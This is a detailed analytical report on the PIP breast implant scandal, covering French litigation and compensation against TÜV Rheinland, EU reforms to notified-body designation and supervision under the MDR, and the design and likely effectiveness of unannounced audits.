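The Cour de cassation returned to the PIP cases in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, it ruled that the certifier could be liable insofar as it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still gives those rulings as the legal position.

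French law on fault is therefore fairly settled, but the damages are not. It is unclear whether the Lyon court has ruled on them, and TÜV has pointed out that any Lyon judgment could go back to the Cour de cassation. Some claimants are permanently out of the litigation because in February and April 2023 the Cour de cassation dismissed appeals by people whose claims the Versailles and Aix courts had declared inadmissible.

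The medical journal Prescrire concluded in 2023 that judges have a fundamental role in holding manufacturers and notified bodies to account. The PIP litigation supports that, but also shows how slow judges can be.

### Who has been paid

The table lists the main French awards against TÜV Rheinland. The last column counts from the discovery of the fraud in March 2010.

| Date and court | Women | Award | Later history | Years |
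|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013, Toulon | About 1,700 | €3,400 each as an advance, €5.8 million in all | Reversed in 2015, retried from 2018 | 3.7 |
| January 2017, Toulon | About 20,000 | €3,000 each as an advance, about €60 million in all | Upheld for 13,456 women in 2021 | 6.8 |
| February 2021, Aix | 13,456 | €3,000 each as an advance, about €40 million in all | Awards at least partly cancelled in 2023, Lyon to decide | 10.9 |
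| May 2021, Paris | Most of about 2,500 | Up to €6,000 each | Largely upheld in 2023 | 11.2 |
| February 2023, Aix | 13 | €7,000 to more than €37,000 each | First final awards | 12.9 |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some women twice. They are also court awards, and although the women received the €5.8 million from the first case, it is unclear how much of the rest TÜV has paid.

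The 13 women in the last row received an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The news site Monitoreamos describes them as a representative sample of a larger group and says that eight were Venezuelan. If 20,000 women received the same average, the total would be about €331 million. That is far more than the courts had awarded in advances, but well below the "billions" that claimants wanted in 2018, according to *PIP breast implant scandal enters next phase* (Louis, 2018).

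Insurers have contributed much less, as far as the court rulings show. Allianz said that the authorities had forced it to insure PIP and that PIP had deceived it too. The Toulon court refused to annul the policies. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a court in Avignon ordered Allianz to pay €4,000, and that the Aix appeal court later ordered it to compensate 29 women treated in France and Monaco but capped its cover at €3 million. If all 30,000 women in France with PIP implants had shared that sum, each would have received €100.

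TÜV's own insurer, HDI Global, appealed alongside it in a separate case, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 25 mai 2021* (2021). It is unclear how the two have divided the cost.

The German health insurer that sued TÜV had also paid for surgery. Britain's National Health Service had promised to do the same where clinics would not help. In France, surgeons had removed PIP implants from more than 18,000 women by October 2018, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, more than four years before any court made a final award against TÜV.

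## How notified bodies are now designated and supervised

Under the Medical Devices Directive, each member state decided which organisations could act as notified bodies, and every other member state had to accept their certificates. A government that vetted its notified bodies carelessly therefore put patients across Europe at risk. For example, German officials were responsible for ensuring that TÜV Rheinland was competent, but at least 88,500 of the women with PIP implants lived in Britain, France and Spain.

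The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) describes significant differences in how states designated and monitored notified bodies, and in how thoroughly those bodies assessed manufacturers. The bodies themselves acknowledged these differences. The Commission worried about competition as well as safety. Manufacturers could apply to a notified body in any country, so a strict authority risked driving business away from the bodies it supervised.

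### The 2012 joint plan

In February 2012 the Commission agreed a Joint Plan for Immediate Actions with the member states. New legislation would take years, so the plan had to work within the existing directive. It asked states to re-examine every notified body that handled class III devices and proposed that auditors from several countries inspect notified bodies together. The Commission also used the PIP case as a "stress test" of the draft law it published that September.

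By the end of 2012, nearly all the countries concerned said they had re-assessed their notified bodies for high-risk devices. At least eight had ordered corrective measures or narrowed the range of devices a body could certify, and one body had asked to give up its designation. The authorities that found these problems had already been supervising the bodies, which suggests that many authorities had not been checking closely.

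The joint inspections began in early 2013. Each team combined the national designating authority, experts from other countries' authorities and staff from the Commission's audit service, the Food and Veterinary Office. Nobody had the power under the directive to impose these visits, so they were voluntary at first. The series ended in November 2014 after 25 assessments in 23 countries, according to the European Commission. Three of the countries (Norway, Switzerland and Turkey) were outside the EU but had notified bodies under agreements with it.

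By May 2014 the teams had visited 22 of the countries, and each assessment found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the rules. In about half the countries, between one and six of these failures were major. Some bodies had to stop work temporarily, accept a narrower scope or re-assess every certificate they had issued. One lost its designation. Several others closed during 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them. The Commission does not give their reasons, but some may have closed to avoid inspection.

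FDAnews' *EU is ‘Raising the Bar’ on Notified Bodies, Joint Audits Report Shows* gives a milder account. It quotes an interim report that called compliance "generally satisfactory" despite finding multiple problems with organisation and quality management. The two accounts are compatible if most failures were minor, but major failures in half the countries are hard to call satisfactory. The teams usually visited one body per country, so their results do not give a failure rate for notified bodies as a whole.

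The most common problems were poor evidence of staff qualifications, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence, and poor sampling of technical files for class IIa and IIb devices. Fixing these would have done little to catch PIP, whose paperwork described a gel that most of its implants did not contain. The teams also found weaknesses in some designating authorities, and at least one member state quickly strengthened its authority's staff and expertise in response.

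The plan also tried to get incident reports to notified bodies. Most member states said they had asked their notified bodies to require manufacturers, by contract, to pass on these reports. Data protection rules prevented the Commission from giving notified bodies access to the reports in Eudamed, the European database of medical devices. Many national authorities instead began sending notified bodies targeted warnings on a standard form.

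Regulators also began to talk to each other more. From July 2012 the Commission chaired monthly conference calls about incidents. An average of 23 countries took part, but five never did. Four member states supplied three quarters of the 72 cases discussed by April 2014. Many member states admitted that they lacked the staff and money to look for dangerous devices before somebody complained. Ten countries joined a project to inspect devices together, and six of them reported full results.

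### Regulation 920/2013

The European Commission made joint assessments compulsory on 24 September 2013 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013*. The Commission could not rewrite the directive, so the regulation set out how member states had to interpret its short list of criteria for notified bodies. The preamble attributes the differences between notified bodies to technical progress. It does not mention the PIP fraud, which did not depend on new technology.

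A member state now had to assess an applicant together with representatives of two other member states and the Commission. These representatives took part in the visit and wrote their own report within 45 days. The authorities of all the other member states could read the reports, ask questions and make recommendations. The home authority could reject their advice but had to explain why.

Designations could last five years at most. Bodies that already held longer or open-ended designations had to renew them within three years, so they too had to undergo a joint assessment. Between renewals, the home authority had to visit each body, review its files and watch its auditors at work. It had to do this at least every 12 months for bodies with more than 100 clients and every 18 months for the rest.

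Authorities had carried out five compulsory joint assessments by April 2014, and one led to the rejection of a new applicant. The Commission's later overview of the assessments up to January 2017 concluded that they had helped countries interpret the criteria in the same way. The Commission was judging its own programme, but the early results support its conclusion. Teams with outside members found failures at every body they assessed, and some bodies lost part or all of their work as a result.

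The 2013 regulation left one large gap. The Commission could investigate a notified body, but it could only ask the home state to act if the body fell short.

### The Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, put the system on a firmer legal basis. Member states had to write the old directive into their own laws, whereas an EU regulation applies directly and in the same words in every member state. This section describes the articles and annexes as they appear in the original 2017 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, except where it mentions later changes.

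The MDR kept the directive's basic arrangement, including the manufacturer's right to choose its notified body, but it requires more evidence. Makers of implants and class III devices must carry out clinical investigations unless an exception applies. For a new class III implant, the notified body usually has to send its assessment of the clinical evidence to the Commission, which passes it to a panel of independent experts. The panel decides whether to give an opinion. The notified body does not have to follow the opinion, but the Commission publishes it and the body's reasons for not following it.

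Every existing notified body had to apply for a new designation and go through the procedure in Articles 38 to 42.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The organisation applies to its national authority, which checks that the application is complete and sends it to the Commission | 30 days for the check |
| National review | The authority writes a preliminary assessment report | None |
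| Joint assessment team | The Commission appoints a team, normally one expert of its own and two from other member states | 14 days |
| Document review | The team examines the application and can question the authority about it | 90 days |
| On-site assessment | The authority leads a visit with the team, which can include subsidiaries and subcontractors | None |
| Corrective plan | The applicant explains the cause of each failure and how it will put it right, and the authority and the team review the plan | The authority sets one |
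| Final report and opinion | The authority submits its report and draft designation, and the team gives its opinion | 21 days for the opinion |
| Recommendation | The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of experts from the member states, advises on the designation | 42 days |
| Notification | The member state notifies the Commission and the other states, which have 28 days to object | 42 days to publication |

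An organisation can start work as a notified body the day after the Commission publishes its designation. The designation lists the types of device it may assess, so an organisation designated only for software cannot certify implants.

The home country still makes the final decision, and it can designate a body that every other member state thinks is unfit. Its authority must consider the coordination group's recommendation but can reject it if it gives reasons. If another member state or the Commission then objects, the group gives a further opinion and the home country has 40 days to reply. If the home country stands by its decision, the Commission must publish the designation within 14 days.

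The Commission cannot veto a government's designation of a notified body, but this weakness is limited because the government would have to defend its decision in writing against a detailed assessment by outsiders. Under the 1993 directive, it did not have to explain its decision to anyone. The Commission can also remove a bad notified body later.

### How long designation takes

The fixed time limits add up to 239 days, or about eight months, if nobody objects. An objection can add about three months. But several of the slowest steps have no fixed limit.

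Slides dated 7 December 2020, *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process*, show where applicants were held up. Fifty organisations had applied under the MDR and three had withdrawn. Forty-two had been through the on-site assessment, but only 28 had completed the joint team's review of their corrective plans. Authorities had finished final reports on 21, and 18 had been designated. The MDR had been adopted more than three and a half years earlier and would apply in less than six months.

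The corrective plans seem to have caused much of the delay. That is partly a good sign, since it means assessors were finding problems to correct. The Medical Device Coordination Group has drawn on problems from these assessments in its guidance, *MDCG 2019-6 Rev.5*, so later applicants at least know what assessors tend to object to.

Excluding those in Turkey, 44 of the 49 bodies still designated under the old directives had applied for designation under the new rules by December 2020. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 notified bodies in its latest survey, but that figure includes bodies designated only under the MDR's sister regulation for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. Designation started slowly, which contributed to a shortage of certification capacity.

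### Supervision after designation

Article 44 requires the home authority to reassess every notified body at least once a year, with a visit to its premises. The authority must also observe the body's auditors at work in a manufacturer's factory. It can visit the notified body's offices unannounced, and it must follow up complaints and take account of incident reports.

File reviews are perhaps the most demanding part of supervision. Under Article 45, the authority samples the notified body's assessments, especially those of high-risk devices, and checks whether the manufacturer's documents support the body's conclusions. The authority, which the manufacturer does not pay, now has a reasonable chance of catching a superficial review of a design dossier.

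Authorities in other countries have also gained some power. They can now question a foreign notified body directly about a particular assessment, and it must answer within 15 days. The British complaint of 2007 about PIP had to go through the German authority, and the reply took about seven months. A faster reply might have had just as little substance, but if an answer is unsatisfactory, the home authority must now make sure that the notified body deals with the request, unless there is a legitimate reason not to.

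The annual checks still depend on the home authority. Outside experts return for the full reassessment, which the MDR originally required three years after designation and every four years after that. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/502* (2023) changed both intervals to five years, according to Mondaq's *Amendments to the frequency of full reassessments regarding MDR and IVDR*, which attributes the change to serious difficulties in getting devices certified under the new rules.

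For a body designated in early 2021, the change moved the first full reassessment from early 2024 to early 2026. GMP Publishing notes that authorities can still reassess a body sooner if necessary. Authorities could also stop reassessments that were already under way in March 2023, after considering their own resources and the results of the annual checks.

The Commission had a decent reason for the delay, because staff preparing for a reassessment are not certifying devices. But it chose to cut back the only regular check of notified bodies that involves outsiders. If a national authority is too friendly with its notified bodies, its annual visits will not reveal that. The MDR also requires the authorities to review one another every third year, but these reviews mainly cover the authority and only indirectly the bodies it supervises.

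Member states report every year on their monitoring of notified bodies, but only a summary of each report is public. The European Commission (2026) published the summaries for 2025 in July 2026. According to Medtech Insight's *EU MDR Focus*, an EU court overruled the Commission's refusal to release parts of a joint assessment team's final report, but accepted that other parts could stay secret to protect the notified body's commercial interests and reputation. Patients and surgeons therefore cannot easily find out which notified bodies do poor work.

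### Suspension and withdrawal

If a notified body stops meeting the requirements or fails to correct its mistakes, the home authority must, under Article 46, suspend, restrict or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A suspension can last up to a year, and the authority can renew it once. The authority must also identify which certificates the body should never have issued and make the body suspend or withdraw them where safety requires.

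A large notified body may have certified thousands of devices that hospitals use every day, and an authority would be very reluctant to act against it if all its certificates lapsed overnight. The MDR therefore lets good certificates remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation. This applies only if the regulator in the manufacturer's country confirms that the device has no safety problem and another notified body agrees in writing to take it on. The regulator can then extend the period by three months at a time, up to twelve months in total.

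This makes withdrawal a more credible threat, but it depends on other notified bodies having spare staff. Everyone involved knows that closing a large one would still be very disruptive.

Article 47 lets the Commission step in when a home authority does nothing. The Commission must investigate concerns about any notified body, and it can start a new joint assessment if the national investigation does not settle them. It can also ask the member state to act and, if the member state refuses, suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. This is the most important legal change from 2013, because a government can no longer protect a failing notified body indefinitely.

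### What Annex VII requires of a notified body

The directive's criteria for notified bodies were brief. Annex VII of the MDR replaces them with detailed rules on organisation, staff and procedure. In May 2026 the European Commission added uniform requirements for quality management and procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*.

#### Independence

A notified body cannot advise a manufacturer on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices it assesses, and it cannot be linked to an organisation that sells such advice. Staff who used to work for a client, or advised it, cannot work on that client's assessments for three years. Senior managers must publish declarations of interest.

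Other rules are meant to limit how far notified bodies compete on leniency. A notified body must publish its standard fees and cannot advertise itself as quicker, easier or less strict than its competitors. If a manufacturer withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must tell all other notified bodies, and the manufacturer must declare any earlier refusal or withdrawal when it applies elsewhere. A manufacturer can still change notified bodies after it has its certificate.

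The MDR's rule on assessors' pay is slightly weaker than the rules it replaced. Both the directive and the 2013 regulation said that pay could not depend on the number of assessments or their results, but Annex VII of the MDR mentions only the results. A bonus for finishing more assessments would discourage an auditor from spending an extra day in the purchasing records, though it would not reward the auditor for passing PIP. The MDR's general ban on financial pressure might still prohibit such a bonus.

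#### Competence and subcontracting

An auditor needs a relevant degree or equivalent qualification and four years' experience in healthcare products or related work, including two in quality management. Auditors must also have training that enables them to "challenge quality management systems". The people who review a device's technical file need two years' experience with that kind of device or technology, or with the scientific questions involved. The notified body must also have clinical experts permanently available.

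The people who make the final decision on a certificate must be the notified body's own employees, and they cannot have carried out the assessment. This protects against an auditor who has become fond of a client. It protects less against an auditor who leaves things out, because the decision-maker still works from the auditor's report. French courts found such omissions in the reports TÜV Rheinland France sent to Germany.

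Annex VII also bars a notified body from subcontracting a whole audit, or any auditing to another auditing or certification organisation. The notified body must sign its contracts with manufacturers directly. TÜV Rheinland France's role in PIP's commercial dealings with the German notified body would be hard to defend under these rules. Notified bodies can still use their own subsidiaries for assessment work, but they take full responsibility for it, and the home authority supervises the subsidiary too.

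#### Liability insurance

Under Annex VII, a notified body's liability insurance must match the scale and geographic range of its work and the risks of the devices it certifies. It must also cover cases where the body has to withdraw certificates, so that the body is less likely to leave a bad certificate in place for fear of being sued by the manufacturer.

The annex does not set a minimum sum or state that the insurance is meant to compensate patients, so it does not clearly fill the gap the Court of Justice found in the directive's insurance rule. Better insurance helps a patient only after she has won under national law, but it could matter a good deal then, since even modest awards to thousands of women may add up to more than a small notified body could pay.

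#### Changing the lead auditor

Annex IX, which covers audits of manufacturers, limits how long an auditor may serve one manufacturer. A notified body must rotate the members of its audit teams, and "as a general rule" a lead auditor can neither lead nor attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Without the ban on attending, the old lead auditor could come back the next year as an ordinary member of the team.

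Rotation means losing an auditor who knows the factory. Someone who has visited several times may notice that something has changed, whereas a new auditor spends much of the first visit learning how the company works. Rotation also doesn't remove the commercial pressure to please the manufacturer, because the new auditor works for the same notified body and the manufacturer is still its client. The rule does not specify how long the old lead auditor has to stay away.

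It is still probably worth having, because an auditor who has recorded the same faults for years can easily start to see them as normal. A newcomer in November 2004 might have been more surprised to find a factory making gel implants without buying any approved gel. But a newcomer who looked only at individual orders, as the procedure suggested, would also have missed the lack of gel purchases.

### TÜV Rheinland under the new rules

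TÜV Rheinland would almost certainly have passed a joint assessment in 2002. It was a large, established company with documented procedures, and assessors mostly check whether a notified body has qualified staff and suitable procedures, and whether it follows those procedures. If TÜV's procedures did not include adding up a client's purchases, the assessors would have had no particular reason to object, because the law did not require this.

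File reviews would not have found the fraud either. An official who read PIP's design dossier would have seen the evidence about NuSil's gel and agreed that it supported the certificate.

Watching an audit would have been more likely to catch the fraud, but the chance was still small. Suppose a notified body carries out 500 audits a year and its authority watches five of them. Each audit then has a 1% chance of being observed, and the chance that an official would have attended at least one of the six audits of PIP after October 2002 is about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). A focus on high-risk devices would raise that somewhat. Even then, the official would have seen the factory after PIP, which knew the auditors were coming, had hidden the industrial silicone.

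Better information flow could have made more difference. A manufacturer's contract must now require it to tell its notified body about incident reports, and regulators can also send information. A notified body that receives a report must decide how to respond, and can make an unannounced visit or test products if the certificate seems to be at risk. TÜV Rheinland could not then have argued that nobody had told it about the ruptures. This would probably have helped most in 2008 and 2009, when reports were increasing, and much less in the early years of the fraud. But PIP was also bad at reporting incidents, so TÜV Rheinland would have learned of the ruptures only if PIP had been honest or regulators had forwarded what surgeons told them.

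Under the current rules, PIP would still have chosen TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees, but a notified body that is lenient to keep a client now risks losing its designation. Suppose a notified body has 1,000 clients who each pay it €20,000 a year. Losing one client would cost it €20,000 a year, and losing its designation would cost it €20 million. If going easy on one client raised its chance of losing its designation in a given year by more than 0.1 percentage points, it would be better off financially being strict and letting the client leave.

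That is a low bar, and it is the best argument for the new system. But the system works only if the authority can tell a lax audit from a careful one. It often can when the file contains the evidence, such as a poor review of clinical data or an unqualified auditor. It would also have noticed that TÜV Rheinland did not audit PIP in 2005, since audits must now take place at least every 12 months. But a routine audit of a company that has hidden its fraud produces much the same report as one of an honest company, so an official would have had trouble telling them apart.

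In 2014, the Commission explained the scandal by saying that nobody had tested the implants in a laboratory and that notified bodies had always announced their audits. Neither problem was mainly about how Germany chose or supervised TÜV Rheinland. Stricter designation would probably have removed some weak notified bodies and made the rest more careful, but to catch PIP, auditors also needed different instructions for what to do at the factory.

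## Unannounced audits and checks on materials and products

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013; Recommendation 2013/473/EU) covers how notified bodies should audit manufacturers and when they should arrive without notice. The Commission issued it the same day it made joint assessments compulsory. The directive had allowed surprise visits for twenty years, but the Commission acknowledged that there was no established practice for them.

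The recommendation was not binding, but the Commission asked member states to consider whether a notified body was ready to make unannounced visits when deciding on its designation. BSI, a British notified body, told its clients that the recommendation was "not optional", because the British and German authorities expected BSI to follow it if it wanted to stay designated. According to BSI's *Unannounced Audits Frequently Asked Questions* (2014), only one of the 28 member states did not intend to enforce it.

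### The recommendation and the failures at PIP

The table compares the main provisions with TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP.

| What a notified body should do | What TÜV Rheinland did at PIP |
|---|---|
| Visit without notice at least once every three years, at unpredictable times | Gave notice of its visits, so PIP could hide its gel |
| Send at least two auditors for at least one day | Spent between one and four days on each visit |
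| Visit a crucial supplier if that gives better control | Never visited NuSil |
| Take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, and trace its materials | Followed batches through records that PIP had falsified |
| Sample several types of device for testing, if it also examines designs | Never took an implant from the production line for analysis |
| Compare the approved raw material with the number of finished products | Checked orders but did not add them up |
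| Secure access to the factory by contract | Already had PIP's promise to allow all necessary inspections |

Notified bodies were supposed to make unannounced visits at least once every three years, and more often if the devices were high-risk or frequently failed to comply, or if there were specific reasons for suspicion. Even at one visit every three years, PIP would have had at least two during its seven and a half years of fraud.

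The rule on audit length would have made little difference, since TÜV Rheinland's auditors already spent enough time in the factory. A second auditor could have helped more, because one could have talked to the managers while the other went straight to the mixing room.

The provision on suppliers fits the PIP case closely. BSI's examples of a crucial supplier include one that provides the silicone gel for an implant. PIP's gel supplier was NuSil, whose sales records would have revealed the fraud. The Commission also advised notified bodies not to sign a contract with a manufacturer unless they would have access to all its critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers.

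Under the recommendation, auditors should check that the quantity of approved material is consistent with the number of finished products wherever swapping raw materials could be dangerous. The European Commission gave PIP as the example. This material balance is part of ordinary quality system audits, so it does not require an unannounced visit. It is probably the most useful provision for catching a fraud like PIP's, and TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that it had no duty to make such a check.

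The rules on testing were weaker. A notified body that had examined a device's design, as TÜV Rheinland had, was supposed to sample at least three device types, or at least every hundredth type if the manufacturer made more than 99. But the basic check on a device from the production line included a test only "if necessary". Any test followed the manufacturer's own procedure, and the manufacturer could run it while the auditors watched.

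The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Testing during unannounced Audits* (2014), a guide to applying the recommendation, made these witnessed tests the preferred option. It advised notified bodies to take as few samples as possible for testing elsewhere, and to use an outside laboratory mainly when they had grounds for suspicion or the manufacturer could not show that its product complied. Three of the nine people who wrote it worked for Siemens, Fujifilm or COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment. Witnessed tests make sense for hospital scanners, which are hard to send to a laboratory, but they would have been much less useful for identifying PIP's gel.

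The same guide also softened the rule on frequency. It suggested one surprise visit every three years for a class III manufacturer with few failures and no grounds for suspicion, the same frequency as for makers of the lowest-risk devices that needed a notified body. BSI planned to visit makers of high-risk devices every two years, in line with the notified bodies' own code of conduct.

### What the MDR made compulsory

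EU legislators put much of this into binding law in Annex IX of the MDR (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017). Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once every 12 months and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The binding rules are stricter than the recommendation in some ways and looser in others.

| | Recommendation of 2013 | MDR, Annex IX |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency of surprise visits | Every three years | Every five years |
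| Relation to the yearly audit | In addition to it | Can be combined with it |
| Team and length | At least two auditors for one day | No minimum |
| Tests of finished products | Partly optional | Compulsory, on an adequate sample from production or the market |
| Material balance | Any risk class, where swapping materials could be dangerous | Class III only, "where appropriate" |
| If a sample does not match the approved design | No specific sanction | The notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate |

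The MDR's main improvement is in testing. The notified body must choose its sampling criteria and test procedure before an unannounced audit. It can also take devices from the market, which makes it much harder for a manufacturer to choose which devices are tested.

For class III devices, the surveillance assessment must also include a test of the approved materials that are essential to the device. PIP might have passed this test at an announced audit by giving the auditors genuine NuSil gel. The quantity check would have been harder to pass, but it is required only "where appropriate", which leaves notified bodies some room to skip it. After PIP, a notified body would struggle to justify skipping it for a breast implant.

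The longer interval is the clearest step backwards. The Swedish notified body RISE describes its procedures in *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities* and promises at least one unannounced audit during each five-year certificate. A notified body that aimed only for one visit per certificate could visit early in one and late in the next, leaving a gap of nearly ten years, although this would be hard to reconcile with the MDR's wording. RISE also says that it can carry out the audit at a critical contractor's premises instead of the manufacturer's.

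Combining an unannounced visit with the yearly audit saves money but may make the visit easier to predict. A manufacturer usually audited in November could have everything in order by October.

The MDR requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and an incident report can prompt an extra one. The Commission can set a higher minimum frequency, but in December 2025 it proposed limiting unannounced audits mainly to cases of concern, according to *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), a paper from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies.

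### One visit, from planning to report

In March 2014, BSI described its plans for unannounced visits to its clients. It was then running a trial, and the full programme began in April.

#### Choosing the site

The manufacturer would already have given BSI a list of its critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers. The BSI manager responsible for the client would write a brief on the company's devices, processes and past failures. BSI could then choose to visit the implant factory or, for example, the gel supplier. It would not show the manufacturer its plan or warn it before visiting the supplier. The 2014 guide, by contrast, told notified bodies to discuss their strategy for unannounced visits with the manufacturer. The MDR now requires notified bodies to keep their plans for these visits secret.

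BSI would normally send one expert on quality systems and one on the product, and would try to avoid sending the client's usual auditors. It would also check when the factory was closed, because manufacturers have to report periods when they are not making the certified devices.

#### At the factory

The auditors could arrive at any time, including during a night shift. They would show identification at reception, ask for the most senior manager on site and explain why they had come. They would then inspect devices in production, watch tests and compare both with the approved specifications.

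If important staff were away, the audit would go ahead without them where possible, since BSI expected companies to train other people to receive auditors. If the chosen production line was idle, the team could inspect a different device. This is sensible when the company is honest, but a dishonest one could claim that the line using the wrong gel was not running that week. The auditors would then do better to take finished implants from the warehouse, as the recommendation allowed.

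#### If the company refuses entry

A manufacturer that refused to let the auditors in, or to pay for the visit, could be in breach of its contract. BSI would then have to consider suspending and eventually withdrawing the manufacturer's certificate. BSI admitted that the answer was "not straightforward" if a supplier refused, because the supplier had no contract with BSI. A supplier's refusal would still put the manufacturer's certificate at risk, so manufacturers had a reason to require access for auditors in their supply contracts.

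BSI would judge excuses case by case and might reschedule the visit. A company with industrial silicone in plain view would have a strong incentive to find a good excuse. If BSI came back a month later, the company would have had more warning than AFSSAPS gave PIP in 2010. BSI might also have to reschedule if another regulator, such as the FDA, was already inspecting the factory.

#### Sites abroad

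Foreign sites are common. In 2016, 68% of the manufacturers that held certificates from 21 notified bodies were outside the EU, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2016* (2025). Auditors who need a visa usually need an invitation, and asking for one would reveal the visit. The Commission's solution was for manufacturers to sign invitations in advance, with the dates left blank for the notified body to fill in. Suppliers had to provide similar invitations, and the contract had to cover the auditors' security.

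The United States has faced the same problem. The FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, 94 of the 114 pilot inspections in India and 16 of the 28 in China had been unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories. Unannounced inspections abroad are therefore practical, at least for a government agency, though these figures do not show what the inspectors found.

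#### The report

Before leaving, the auditors would give the company a short summary of what they had found. BSI would send the written report about a week later. The company would have to propose corrections, and BSI would check them at its next routine audit. After a visit to a supplier, only the manufacturer would receive the report.

### The chance of catching a continuing fraud

Suppose that a surprise visit has a 50% chance of exposing a fraud, and that each visit is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of discovery per visit and *n* is the number of visits, the chance of discovering the fraud at least once is

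1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Over ten years, a notified body that made only the recommendation's minimum of three visits would have an 87.5% chance of catching the fraud (1 − 0.5³). With the MDR's minimum of two visits, the chance would be 75% (1 − 0.5²). The MDR's longer interval between visits therefore doubles the chance that the fraud goes undetected, from 12.5% to 25%.

It also delays discovery of the fraud. If visits are evenly spaced and the fraud starts at a random time, the first visit comes after half an interval on average. If each visit has a 50% chance of uncovering the fraud, discovery takes two visits on average, which adds another full interval. The average delay is then 4.5 years with visits every three years and 7.5 years with visits every five, which is about how long PIP's fraud lasted.

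Better visits can make up for having fewer of them. Two visits that each had a 65% chance of discovery would together do about as well as three visits at 50%. A laboratory test that can identify the gel could easily raise a visit's chance of discovery by that much.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP six times after October 2002. If each visit had had an independent 50% chance of exposing the fraud, the chance of all six missing it would have been 1 in 64. The 50% is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real chance, but the bigger problem with this calculation is that the visits were not independent. PIP falsified the same records in the same way, and the auditors used the same method to check them, so if the method failed once it was likely to fail again. Announcing the visits made this worse, but an auditor who arrived by surprise and spent the day reading batch records would also have seen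 NuSil's name on every page.

In the extreme case, any unannounced visit would reveal half of all frauds, while the other half would be too well hidden for such visits ever to find. The first visit would still have a 50% chance of catching a fraud, but the second and third would add nothing. In a less extreme case, each visit might have a 90% chance of catching a fraud if it belongs to the easier half and a 10% chance if it belongs to the harder half. Two visits would then catch 59% of all frauds and three would catch about 64%. The third visit would add less than five percentage points, compared with 12.5 if each visit had an independent 50% chance of catching any fraud.

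Notified bodies can make their checks more independent of one another by varying what they examine. One visit could trace the gel in an implant on the production line, another could focus on purchases and stock, and between visits the notified body could buy implants from a distributor and have them analysed. A company would have to evade all of these checks, which is much harder than evading the same one repeatedly.

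The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Some companies may decide not to cheat because an auditor could arrive on any day. Deterrence could be the main benefit of surprise visits, but it is very hard to measure.

### How many surprise audits took place

In autumn 2012, about half of the member states said they were asking their notified bodies to make surprise visits. The others were waiting for the recommendation.

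The best early count of unannounced audits comes from the joint assessments. Of the 22 notified bodies assessed between February 2013 and February 2014, only five had made any, according to the European Commission. Another 14 had reserved the right to make them, for example in their contracts, but had never used it, so lack of access was not the main reason that surprise visits were rare.

The recommendation seems to have changed practice quickly. At meetings in April 2014, all but one of 42 notified bodies said that their national authorities had asked them to take the recommendation into account. All of them had procedures for unannounced visits or were finishing them, and most were running trials or had already made real visits. These are the notified bodies' own accounts, but the change is large enough to be believable.

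There do not seem to be public EU-wide figures on how many unannounced audits notified bodies have made since 2014, how many found serious problems or whether any exposed a fraud. Team-NB's members withdrew 1,881 certificates in 2016, up from 1,058 in 2014, according to its survey. Unannounced audits may have contributed, but notified bodies also withdrew certificates for other reasons, such as unpaid fees, so the increase is weak evidence that the audits worked.

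Data on cost are also missing, and BSI had not yet set its fees in March 2014, but the staff time is fairly easy to estimate. The 21 notified bodies in Team-NB's survey had about 28,250 certificate holders in 2016. Visiting each of them every three years would take about 9,400 visits a year. With two auditors for one day, that comes to about 18,800 working days, or 86 full-time staff at 220 days a year. The same notified bodies had about 1,800 full-time staff working on medical devices, so the visits would take up just under 5% of their time. If travel, preparation and reports tripled this, it would be about 14%, which is substantial but not impossible.

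### Announced and unannounced inspections in other sectors

The best experiment on surprise inspections comes from Danish hospitals. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 hospitals received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed the inspection would take place in the two days before it. The inspectors arrived about three months early at the hospitals in the unannounced group.

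The inspectors checked 113 indicators of good practice and made more than 16,000 ratings. Hospitals fully met the standards in about 96% of ratings in both groups. The unannounced group did worse by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of five points, and the results make a difference that large very unlikely.

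This is good evidence that surprise made little difference in the trial, but a poor guide to PIP. The researchers had agreed not to publish the hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so hospitals that expected a visit had little reason to prepare for it. PIP's management, by contrast, could have lost the company if an audit had exposed the fraud. The inspectors in the trial were also looking for ordinary lapses in care, which are harder to correct before a visit than a few drums of silicone are to remove.

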